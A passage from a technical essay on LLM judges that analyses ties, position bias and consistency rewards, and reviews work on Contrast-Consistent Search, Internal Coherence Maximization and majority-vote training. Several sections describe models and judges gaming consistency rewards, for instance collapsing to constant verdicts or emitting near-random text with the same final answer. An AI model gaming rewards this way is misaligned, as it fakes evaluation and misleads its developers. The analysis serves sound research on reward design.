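Here *c* is the share of pairs in use that are identical, *F* is the penalty for a false preference between identical answers, and *T* is the penalty for a tie on a signal pair. The two judges in the main study had no false preferences on clones, so only the second part matters for them. The table applies it to their verdicts, counting the one unreadable reply as wrong, and adds a judge that always ties.

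| Cost of a tie | Qwen2.5 neutral | Qwen2.5 strict | Qwen3.6 neutral | Qwen3.6 strict | Always ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.172 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.173 | 0.165 | 0.116 | 0.154 | 0.250 |
| 0.50 | 0.174 | 0.248 | 0.120 | 0.172 | 0.500 |
| 1.00 | 0.176 | 0.412 | 0.127 | 0.206 | 1.000 |

The strict prompt is better for Qwen2.5 if a tie is less than about 0.27 times as bad as a wrong verdict. It is worse for Qwen3.6 however ties and errors are weighted, because it produced more of both.

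In the first row, where a tie counts as only a tenth as bad as an error, the always-tie judge beats all four real ones. If ties really do that little harm, this ranking is right, because the real judges make too many mistakes to be worth consulting and sending every pair to a person is the better policy. But someone who sets a low weight for ties without thinking about it will select a judge that gives no information. Usami and colleagues haven't tested whether choosing judges by this equation reduces losses in practice.

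### Consistency by the size of the gap

A judge that changes its verdict on two nearly equal answers has done something different from one that does so on the tilt and distance answers. Brocai and Becker, who defend judges that fail many swaps, base their argument on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking. Each text has a strength, and the chance that one text beats another depends on the difference *d* between their strengths:

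*chance that the stronger text wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))*

The stronger text wins 55% of the time when the difference *d* is 0.2, so a verdict for the weaker one is hardly surprising, but it wins 95% of the time when *d* is 3. The logarithms of the two outcomes' probabilities differ by *d*, so reversing a verdict on the second pair changes the evidence for the ranking 15 times as much as reversing one on the first.

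They illustrate this with simulated judges that all agree with simulated people on exactly 60% of pairs and differ only in which pairs they disagree on. The final ranking gets worse as more of the disagreements fall on pairs that are far apart.

In the test with real judges, the six small models compared not only the 200 school texts but also 200 student essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. The table shows how often each judge picked the same school text in both orders, over all pairs and over the quarters with the smallest and largest differences in the teachers' ranking:

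| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Farthest quarter | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |

Apart from Gemma-3-4B, the judges have similar overall consistency, and their order on that measure is a poor guide to how well they rank the texts. Gemma-3-12B was less consistent than GPT-5.4-nano over all pairs, and especially on close ones, but it ranked the texts much better. The judges' order by consistency on the farthest quarter of pairs is closer to their order by ranking quality.

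Brocai and Becker compared five measures with ranking accuracy over both collections. Only consistency on far pairs had a statistically significant correlation, at 0.897. The correlation was 0.245 for consistency on close pairs and −0.608 for the rate of transitivity violations. There were only 12 data points, from six judges on two collections, so the weaker correlations may be real too. The study shows that far pairs give the clearest signal, but it doesn't show that overall consistency gives none. Measuring consistency on far pairs also requires labels, because someone has to know which pairs are far apart.

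Gemma-3-4B, the judge that mostly chose the first slot, did much the same on the essays as on the school texts. It kept its verdict on only 34% of pairs, compared with 73% for GPT-5.4-mini, but the two judges' rankings correlated about equally with the human scores (0.668 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.674 for GPT-5.4-mini).

In terms of the two thresholds, this judge apparently picks the first text unless the second is clearly better. When the texts are similar, it picks whichever comes first, so combining the verdicts from both orders gives a tie. A clearly better text wins in either position. The combined verdicts are therefore much like those of a judge without position bias that misses small differences. The transitivity results fit this description. On the school texts, 27.2% of triples had an indifference violation, but there were no cycles or broken chains, which is the pattern Luce's semiorders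 allow.

A ranking can be built from a fairly small share of clear verdicts. If the judge compared every pair of 200 texts, it made 19,900 comparisons, and clear verdicts in 22% of them would give each text about 44 on average.

A judge can therefore be heavily biased towards one slot and still respond to the answers. A judge that ignored the answers and always chose the same slot would keep its verdict on none of the far pairs when the order was swapped, but Gemma-3-4B kept it on 46% of them. On the quality ladder, Llama-3.1-8B likewise followed the slot on equal answers but was perfect on the largest gap. However, more than half of Gemma-3-4B's verdicts on the farthest school texts still changed with the order, so almost any of the other five judges would be better for a verdict on one particular pair. A good ranking correlation also doesn't show that a judge can separate texts in the middle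 of the ranking, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that Gemma-3-4B can't.

They tested only small models on educational texts. They expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve, for instance on leaderboards where the leading models are nearly equal.

### Questions with several right answers

Pointwise judges need a test on equal answers too, and identical copies won't do, since a judge at temperature zero will usually give the same text the same score. RewardBench 2 has a group of 102 questions for this purpose, called *Ties*. One of them is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. Malik and colleagues combine two conditions into one score. Every correct answer must get a higher score than every incorrect one, and the margin between the correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Here are three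 invented judges:

| Judge | Red | Green | Brown | Correct answers on top | Margin larger than spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge | 9 | 8 | 3 | yes | yes (5 against 1) |
| Judge with a favourite colour | 9 | 5 | 4 | yes | no (1 against 4) |
| Middle-score judge | 5 | 5 | 5 | no | no |

The middle-score judge treats red and green alike, as it should, but it fails because it treats brown the same way.

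Doing well on questions with one right answer doesn't guarantee a good score on Ties. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.1 out of 100 on questions about staying on topic and 67.2 on Ties, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.5 and 81.1. Training made a large difference. Reward models, which developers train to score answers, scored 56.0 or 62.4 on Ties when built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained on one of two sets of preferences, and 87.6 when trained on both.

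On the other five groups, where only one of four answers is correct, Malik and colleagues noticed that general-purpose models often gave several answers the same rating. They awarded half a point if the correct answer tied with one other for the top rating, a third if it tied with two, and a quarter if all four tied. A judge that gives every answer the middle score therefore gets 25%, the same as it would get by guessing. Other benchmarks could copy this simple rule, since a tie scores the same as the average result of picking at random among the tied answers.

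Some researchers leave such questions out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of how to write evaluation instructions for AI judges, drops the Ties group from RewardBench 2 because it doesn't fit a format with one correct answer. The remaining 1,763 of the 1,865 questions can't be used to detect a judge that invents differences between equally good answers. Usami and colleagues excluded 51 pairs of correct answers from their results because nobody had checked that the answers in each pair were equally good.

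Checking may not produce a single right verdict either. Suppose one explanation of the seasons is short and simple and another is longer and more complete. A rater could defend the first for a young pupil and the second for an older one, so neither is clearly better, though they aren't identical in quality. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one verdict.

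Most studies make people choose one verdict even when more than one is reasonable, and this can favour the wrong judge. Suppose people and two judges label 100 posts as toxic or not, and both labels are reasonable for 40 of them. People happen to choose "not toxic" for all 40. The first judge labels the 60 clear posts correctly and calls the other 40 toxic, so it agrees with people 60% of the time. The second gets 15 of the clear posts wrong but calls the other 40 "not toxic", so it agrees 85% of the time. The second judge scores higher even though it gave 15 unreasonable labels and the first gave none.

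Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a *response set*, meaning every verdict they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), notes that adding "maybe" to a yes-or-no task can provide the same information, as long as raters always use it when both labels are reasonable. A tie option doesn't do this for pairs of answers unless the instructions define it that way, because a rater may take it to mean that the answers are equally good.

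Response sets are fairer to a judge that actually compares the answers, but they also help one that always declares a tie. If raters accept a tie as reasonable on most pairs, the always-tie judge will give a reasonable verdict on most pairs. A test that uses response sets still needs a good number of pairs like the tilt and distance answers, where only one verdict is defensible.

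## Why a training reward for consistency alone can be met without judging

Signal pairs need labels, and a developer training a judge may not have enough labels. Rewarding consistency instead is tempting because checking it takes no labels. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the judge passes the swap test on a pair, with two ties counting as a pass, and 0 if it fails. *Reinforcement learning* then adjusts the model so that verdicts with above-average rewards become more likely.

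A judge gets the maximum reward on every pair if its verdict depends only on the two answers, not on their order. This includes a judge that always declares a tie, one that always picks the longer answer, and one that picks the answer whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet. With ten pairs and three possible verdicts on each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to give every pair a fixed verdict, and all of them get the maximum reward, including the one that picks the worse answer every time.

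Forbidding ties leaves 1,024 of these, including the longer-answer rule. The first-slot judge gets no reward, but basing the reward on the repeat test would give both it and the middle-score judge the full amount.

### When the reward favours ties

An empty solution can exist without training ever reaching it. Let *q* again be the judge's decisiveness, and let *c* be the chance that two committed verdicts on the same pair name the same answer. If the calls are independent, the swap-score formula gives

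*expected reward = (1 − q)² + cq²*

A judge that never commits gets 1, and one that always commits gets *c*. In between, the reward dips. Its slope is 2*cq* − 2(1 − *q*), which is zero at

*q = 1 ÷ (1 + c)*

This is the lowest point of the curve, so it acts as a tipping point. A judge that is right 80% of the time has a *c* of 0.68 and a tipping point of about 0.60. Training pushes it towards ties if it starts by committing on fewer than 60% of its calls, and towards commitment if it starts above 60%.

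For a single call, whether a tie or a winner earns more reward depends on how often the judge commits. A tie earns the reward if the other call is also a tie, which has probability 1 − *q*, and a winner earns it if the other call names the same winner, which has probability *cq*. When the 80% judge commits half the time, a tie earns 0.50 on average and a winner 0.34. When it commits 70% of the time, a tie earns 0.30 and a winner 0.48.

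| When the judge picks a winner, it ... | *c* | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| is right 95% of the time | 0.905 | 0.52 |
| is right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| picks the same answer in both orders on 22% of pairs | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| always picks the first slot | 0 | 1.00 |

So judges with a strong position bias are the most at risk of learning to call ties. The first-slot judge can earn reward only by calling a tie, and training would push it toward ties as soon as it produced an occasional one.

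A judge's starting point also depends on the prompt and the question. On one of Ai and colleagues' questions about advertisements, GPT-5.4 almost never called a tie and Gemini-3.1-Pro nearly always did. The same reward would push those two judges in opposite directions.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

A judge's ties cluster on particular pairs, so the two calls aren't independent across a whole test set. The formula applies to each pair separately, with its own *q*. Training would turn the pairs that the judge usually ties into constant ties, and the others into firm verdicts. This could improve the judge if it mostly ties on answers that really are close. But a model uses the same parameters for every pair, so training it to tie on some pairs can make it tie more often on the rest.

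The other assumption is that *c* stays fixed, but training will change it too. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analysed a reward equal to the chance that a second sample gives the same answer. If the order of the answers doesn't affect the judge, the swap reward is the same as theirs, with three possible verdicts: the better answer, the worse answer and a tie. They proved that unless something keeps the samples varied, training almost always ends at whichever was most likely at the start. For the 80% judge, the better answer is more likely than a tie when 0.8*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, so the tipping point falls from 0.60 to 0.56. A judge that started at *q* = 0.57 would tie more often at first, but it would also stop picking the worse answer and would end up always picking the better one.

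This explains how a reward for consistency can make a judge more accurate. If a judge is right 80% of the time on every pair and picks a winner often enough, training will make it right every time. If it is always right on 80% of the pairs and always wrong on the rest, it already earns the full reward and learns nothing. On a pair where it leans towards the worse answer, training makes the mistake permanent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for rewards based on majority votes.

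### Contrast-Consistent Search

An early method for extracting knowledge from language models had the same problem. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *Contrast-Consistent Search* to find what a model internally represents as true, even when its written answers are false. The method turns a yes-or-no question, such as whether the Earth's tilt causes the seasons, into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The language model processes both. A small classifier called a *probe* reads the model's internal activations and estimates the probability that each statement is true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No".

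Nobody tells the probe which statements are true. It learns from the fact that the two probabilities should add up to one:

*consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²*

A probe that returns 0.5 for everything has a loss of zero, the best possible. Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term:

*confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²*

The total loss is the sum of the two, averaged over all questions. For the question about the Earth's tilt, it works out as follows:

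| Probe | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both statements | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Confident and right | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The second row shows why the confidence loss alone isn't enough. The last two rows are identical because a probe and its mirror image get the same loss. Burns and colleagues dealt with this by reporting the accuracy of whichever of the two scored higher.

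Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any lean towards one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and a classifier trained on correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't drop.

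*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the two terms as measures of incoherence and indecisiveness. It also notes that a probability of 50% can be a coherent belief, for instance about a coin toss. The confidence loss penalises that belief anyway, much as a ban on ties penalises a judge for recognising that two answers are equal.

The confidence loss removes the undecided probe but none of the stable rules. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe based on any yes-or-no property of a question can reach the lowest possible loss. For example, a probe would have zero loss if it returned 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" whenever the question had an even number of letters, and the reverse otherwise.

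The theorem proves that such probes exist, not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, and trained probes to detect whether each review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of each film from a reader called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

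These distractions were artificial, and the probes did well on ordinary prompts. But two standard statistical methods that don't use the consistency loss also did well, which suggests that the loss contributed little. The probes apparently picked up the most prominent difference between the statements, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise objects that this needn't be knowledge. For a judge, the most prominent difference between two answers might well be their length.

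### Internal Coherence Maximization

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) came closer to training a judge. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that fit together, then trains a model on them. In one of their tasks, each example claims that chatbot response A is more helpful and harmless than response B, and the label is "True" or "False".

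The search gives each set of labels a score:

*score = α × predictability − number of contradictions*

For each example, the method computes the log probability that the language model assigns to its label when given all the other examples with their labels. Predictability is the sum of these log probabilities. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

If the score rewarded only predictability, labeling every example "True" would easily satisfy it, because a model that sees only "True" labels in its prompt will confidently predict "True" for the next example, whatever it contains. On pairs of answers, this would be the first-slot judge, which accepts that A beats B and, after a swap, that B beats A. The second part of the score prevents this by counting two "True" labels on these claims as a contradiction, which in effect builds a swap test into the method.

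The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, which helps it escape bad early choices.

Wen and colleagues report that without the rule against contradictions, the search on pairs of answers almost always gave every pair the same label. This was rare on questions about common misconceptions, where removing the rule did only moderate harm. The rule for those questions is that two different answers can't both be true. Taken literally, it would still allow every answer to be labeled "False", so something else must have kept the labels varied. The rule for pairs works because there is no label for a tie. If there were one, the search could label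 every pair a tie, which would be highly predictable and free of contradictions.

The method worked remarkably well. The table gives the accuracy of Llama models trained on its labels, of the same models trained on existing labels, and of Contrast-Consistent Search:

| Task | Internal Coherence Maximization | Existing labels | Contrast-Consistent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
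| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The existing labels in the last row came from one human rater per pair, while the test labels were the majority vote of four raters. Wen and colleagues also labelled 5,000 pairs with the untrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet and used those labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train a chatbot. On average, the chatbot did as well as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on conversation and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

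The method can't find a standard that the model doesn't already have. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method's labels were no better than random guesses. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. In its account, the useful information comes from the model's original training, and searching for coherent answers raises accuracy when that training reflects the truth well enough.

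### Training on majority votes

There is much more evidence about models that answer questions than about judges. In one popular method, the model answers each question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most frequent one. Like training with the swap reward, this method rewards agreement and needs no labels.

Rewarding consistency alone often works for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics, with 32 answers per problem. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before on new problems, and on two of the three training sets it matched a model trained with correct answers. On the third and largest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed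 by almost the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is the best strategy under such a reward, since identical answers always agree.

In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, once with majority votes and once with correct answers. Agreement rose much faster with majority votes, but accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its limit. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% with majority votes and to 62.7% with correct answers. That gap probably exaggerates the advantage of correct answers, because the test used the training problems and the model trained on correct answers could have memorised them.

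The effect of training on majority votes varies with the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that majority votes reliably helped only models with extra training in mathematics. Another model improved on science questions for about 500 steps, then converged on a single output. *When Models Judge Themselves* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that majority votes lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B on mathematical problems with images from 12.8% to 9.6%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 19.5% to 21.3%.

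One experiment by Hwang and Hwang resembles judging more closely, because the model had to choose from a fixed list. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter from ten options, and training rewarded agreement between its samples. Most of the questions ended up with the same letter, which is the multiple-choice equivalent of a judge that always picks one slot. Nothing about the questions made one letter right for all of them, but training adjusted the same parameters for every question.

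*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also describes early success followed by collapse, but it reports that small training sets prevent the collapse and that even incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when votes can replace verified answers, and says the wider question of when such training works is unsettled.

### Attempts to prevent the collapse

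The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues suggest watching accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers to decide when, so the method still needs some labels.

Another approach is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang gave each answer a bonus that grows as the answer becomes rarer among the samples:

*bonus = −b × log(share of samples with that answer)*

Suppose seven of eight samples agree and one differs. Each of the seven earns 1 for agreeing, but the eighth gets a bonus that is larger than theirs by *b* × log 7. The eighth earns more in total if *b* is above 1 ÷ log 7, or about 0.51. Below that value, the bonus is too weak to stop the majority from taking over. In experiments on free-form mathematics problems, the change occurred at a value of *b* between 0.45 and 0.6, as predicted.

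They had chosen the problems so that the model's most frequent answer was wrong on half of them. With a bonus of 0.6, the model collapsed onto a single answer on almost none of the problems, compared with 66% to 79% of the eligible problems without a bonus. At least one of 32 attempts was right on 71.0% of the problems with the bonus and 56.1% without it, but a single attempt was right only 36.5% of the time with the bonus, against 48.1% without it. When a separate model picked the best of 32 attempts, it did best with attempts from the untrained model (60.3%, against 56.9% after training with the bonus and 52.6% after training without it). A bonus that treats all answers alike can keep the model producing the right answer some of the time, but it can't make that answer the most frequent one when a wrong answer starts out ahead.

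Yang and colleagues weighted the votes by the model's confidence and reduced the influence of questions on which nearly all the samples agreed. Agreement then rose more slowly, but average accuracy improved by only 0.5 to 4.3 points across five models. Rahman and colleagues changed the training that came before reinforcement learning. A small Llama model that had failed to learn from majority votes succeeded after training on 52 billion words and word fragments of mathematics and on worked examples with full reasoning.

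Other remedies use information from outside the vote. Wu and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original model as a judge and used its scores to raise or lower the reward for agreement. This improved all six additional models they tried, including Qwen2-VL-2B, which rose from 12.8% to 16.3%. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the vote only selects an answer, and a formal proof checker determines whether that answer is rewarded. Training stayed stable, while methods that rewarded the model's confidence collapsed. An AI judge worked less well than the proof checker because about a quarter of the answers it approved were wrong.

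The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also covers methods that compare answers to related questions or intervene when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. It notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers even with these safeguards.

### Evidence from judges themselves

No published experiment seems to show that training a judge for consistency alone makes it collapse into constant ties or a single verdict. The closest result is a search by Wen and colleagues that gave every pair the same label, but it changed the labels and not the model. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) did train a judge to agree with itself, and inconsistency fell from 0.709 to 0.375, apparently without the judge giving the same verdict every time. *J1* (2025) avoids the problem by rewarding only verdicts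 that are correct in both orders.

In one respect, judges should collapse more easily than models that answer questions. A judge has only two or three possible verdicts, so it will often fall into repeating one, whereas a model that solves mathematics problems is less likely to give the same number every time by chance. But many judges start out far from constant ties. Those in Awuni and colleagues' panel had an average decisiveness of about 0.97, well above their tipping point of about 0.7, so the swap reward would push such judges towards committing even more often. They would then be more likely to end up following a rule such as length than giving constant ties, and a developer who watched only the tie rate during training wouldn't notice.

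## Training judges for consistency together with correctness or a fixed anchor

A judge that always picks the longer answer passes every consistency test, but it loses reward when training also rewards correctness. Developers who train judges therefore usually reward agreement with something outside the judge. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant method as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches a known label and 0 when it doesn't. Where labels are missing, developers can instead use verdicts from a stronger model or a frozen copy of the judge. These designs differ in how they train a judge to handle ties, and some can still reward a constant verdict.

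### Paying only for verdicts that are right in both orders

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues trained the judges in *J1* on 22,000 pairs of answers without human labels. For 17,000 real chatbot requests, they had a language model alter the request and answer the altered version, then used that as the worse answer to the original request. The other 5,000 pairs are solutions to mathematics problems, where the worse solution reaches the wrong result.

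The judge reasons in writing and then answers "A" or "B". Each training batch contains both orders of every pair. The researchers tried two rewards, one for each correct verdict and one given only if the verdicts in both orders are correct. The table below shows the average reward some idealised judges would get under each, and under a reward for passing the swap test. It assumes that the second and third judges' calls are independent and that the longer answer is better on 60% of pairs.

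| Judge | Passing the swap test | Each correct verdict | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ties | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Always picks the first slot | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The judge that always picks the first answer gets half the reward when each verdict is scored separately, because it is right in one of the two orders. Rewarding a judge only when both verdicts are correct reduces its reward to zero. The judge that always picks the longer answer gets 0.60 under either scheme, so length must be a poor guide to the better answer in the training pairs.

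The main J1 models were trained with the reward for each correct verdict. A separate run of the 8-billion-parameter model used the stricter reward. The table shows results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers that a program can check. The last two columns are calculated from the judge's accuracy in each order.

| Training | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
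| None (Llama 3.1) | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| One random order per pair | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| Both orders, each correct verdict pays | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| Both orders, only two correct verdicts pay | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

The stricter reward cut the share of pairs that the judge got right in only one order by 10.6 points. The share it got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share it got right in neither rose by 5.8. The average accuracy of a single verdict fell from 58.8% to 58.3%, but on JudgeBench it rose from 57.3% to 58.5%. The judge became much more consistent but at best slightly more accurate, even though the reward gave no credit for being wrong in both orders. Perhaps it learned to rely less on order for all pairs, including those whose content it misreads.

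### The pointwise version and its ties

The researchers also trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs. It scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, with one decimal place allowed. It gets a reward of 1 only if the better answer has the higher score, so a judge that gives every answer a 5 gets no reward.

| Pointwise judge, 8 billion parameters | Better answer scored higher | Tie | Correct when scores differed | Accuracy with ties as half right |
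|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, before training | 42.9% | 25.1% | 57% | 55.5% |
| PPE Correctness, after training | 53.8% | 9.4% | 59% | 58.5% |
| JudgeBench, before training | 46.3% | 26.9% | 63% | 59.8% |
| JudgeBench, after training | 57.7% | 8.0% | 63% | 61.7% |

The first column rises by about 11 points on both benchmarks, mostly because the trained judge gives fewer ties. When the scores differed, the trained judge was hardly more accurate than the untrained one. If ties count as half right, the gain is 2 to 3 points.

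When the pairwise judge is scored on a single verdict, it is level with the pointwise judge on PPE Correctness (58.3% and 58.5%) and about 3 points behind on JudgeBench. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judge is better because it scores 53.8% to the pairwise judge's 43.9%, but that comparison counts the pairwise judge as correct only if it is right twice, while the pointwise judge needs only one correct ranking.

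Both versions of the judge train only on pairs with a better and a worse answer, so they never see a case where a tie is right. The pairwise judge has to pick one answer even when shown two copies of the tilt answer. The pointwise judge can give equal scores, but training never rewarded it for doing so, and it may well have learned to score two equally good answers 8.1 and 8.0. Testing for that would require null pairs, in which neither answer is better, but the paper's benchmarks contain only pairs with a labelled winner.

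### Paying for a tie when the reference scores are equal

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, include ties in the reward. Their training data consists of pairs of answers with a reference score for each. The judge first learns from worked examples, then from pairs of good and biased judgments. In the last stage, reinforcement learning pays it by two main rules:

*reward for a comparison = 2 if the verdict matches the order of the reference scores, otherwise 0*

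*reward for a score = 2 − distance from the reference score, but never less than 0*

If both answers have a reference score of 9, only a tie earns the 2. If the scores are 9 and 4, a tie earns nothing.

The formula for this reward compares each of the judge's outputs with the reference scores, not with the judge's other outputs, although the paper describes it as a reward for consistency between scoring and comparing. This makes it safer than the description suggests, because a judge that scored everything 5 and called every pair a tie would earn little, despite being perfectly consistent across the two tasks.

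The reward for a constant verdict depends on the data. In the 7,900 records the researchers sampled, the first answer wins in 47.1%, the second wins in 48.9%, and 3.9% are ties. If the comparisons in the last stage have the same mix, a judge that always declares a tie would earn an average of about 0.08 out of 2 on them. A judge that always picks the first answer would earn 0.94, so the earlier training against position bias still matters. The rule for scores is easier to exploit. If the reference scores were spread evenly over 7, 8 and 9, a judge that always gave an 8 would earn an average of 1.33 out of 2.

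The table compares the original model, a version without the last stage, and the finished judge. PandaLM is a test set with human labels, and the researchers built FairJudge-Benchmark-1K alongside their training data. *Recall* is the share of labels of one type that the judge matches, and *F1* also falls when the judge gives that verdict wrongly. The table averages both over the three verdicts, so ties count for a third of the result however rare they are.

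| Judge | PandaLM, agreement | PandaLM, F1 | FairJudge-Benchmark-1K, agreement | FairJudge-Benchmark-1K, recall | FairJudge-Benchmark-1K, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Without the last stage | 74.5 | 69.5 | 68.9 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| FairJudge-8B | 76.8 | 72.2 | 71.5 | 66.9 | 67.6 |

A judge that never tied could get an F1 of at most 66.7, so the finished judge must have recognised some ties on both test sets. It probably learned to recognise many of them in the last stage. On FairJudge-Benchmark-1K, that stage raised recall by 9.5 points but agreement by only about 2.7, as expected if most of the improvement came on a rare verdict. Recall for each verdict would show whether it did, but the paper reports only the averages.

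Consistency improved less, with the judge's scores and comparisons agreeing on 65.5% of the pairs, up from 60.6% for the original model. Ties had little weight in training. The sampled records contained only about 300 of them, and a judge that never declared a tie would lose less than 4% of the reward for comparisons.

### How much a tie should pay

A developer may want a judge to declare a tie when it can't tell which answer is better, even if one of them is. Suppose the judge gets a reward of 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for a tie. If its preferred answer is better with probability *p*, naming that answer gives an average reward of *p*, so a tie is the best choice exactly when *p* is below *t*.

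With two possible winners, *p* is never below one half, so a payment under 0.5 eliminates ties altogether. A payment of 1 makes the always-tie judge unbeatable. Between these values, *t* sets how sure the judge has to be before it names a winner. Take a judge that is 95% sure on half the pairs and 55% sure on the other half:

| Payment for a tie | Always names a winner | Always ties | Best policy | Reward of the best policy |
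|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | name a winner on every pair | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | tie on the uncertain half | 0.825 |
| 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.97 | tie on every pair | 0.97 |

The reward for a tie should depend on how bad a tie is when the judge is in use. If a tie is a quarter as bad as a wrong verdict, its reward should be 0.75.

The accuracy below which a judge does better by tying changes if the reward covers both orders together. If the judge picks the right winner with probability *p* in each order, and the two calls are independent, it is right both times with probability *p*². A reward of 0.5 for two ties therefore makes tying worthwhile whenever *p* is below about 0.71. A developer who added a half-point for ties to J1's stricter reward might get far more ties than expected.

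Reinforcement learning also responds to how often the judge is right on the training pairs, regardless of the confidence it expresses. A judge that has memorised the labels is always right on those pairs, so it stops declaring ties on them. It may then also stop declaring ties on unfamiliar pairs where it can only guess.

FairJudge rewards a tie only if the answers really are equal, so a tie is the best choice only when "equal" is the most likely of the three labels. A judge that thinks each answer has a 48% chance of being better should pick one of them, because a tie would be right only 4% of the time. This rule trains the judge to use a tie to mean "equally good", while a reward of *t* for a tie on every pair trains it to use a tie to mean "I can't tell". A rule that gave 1 for a tie on equal pairs and *t* for a tie on other pairs could encourage both uses.

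### Matching a frozen copy of the judge

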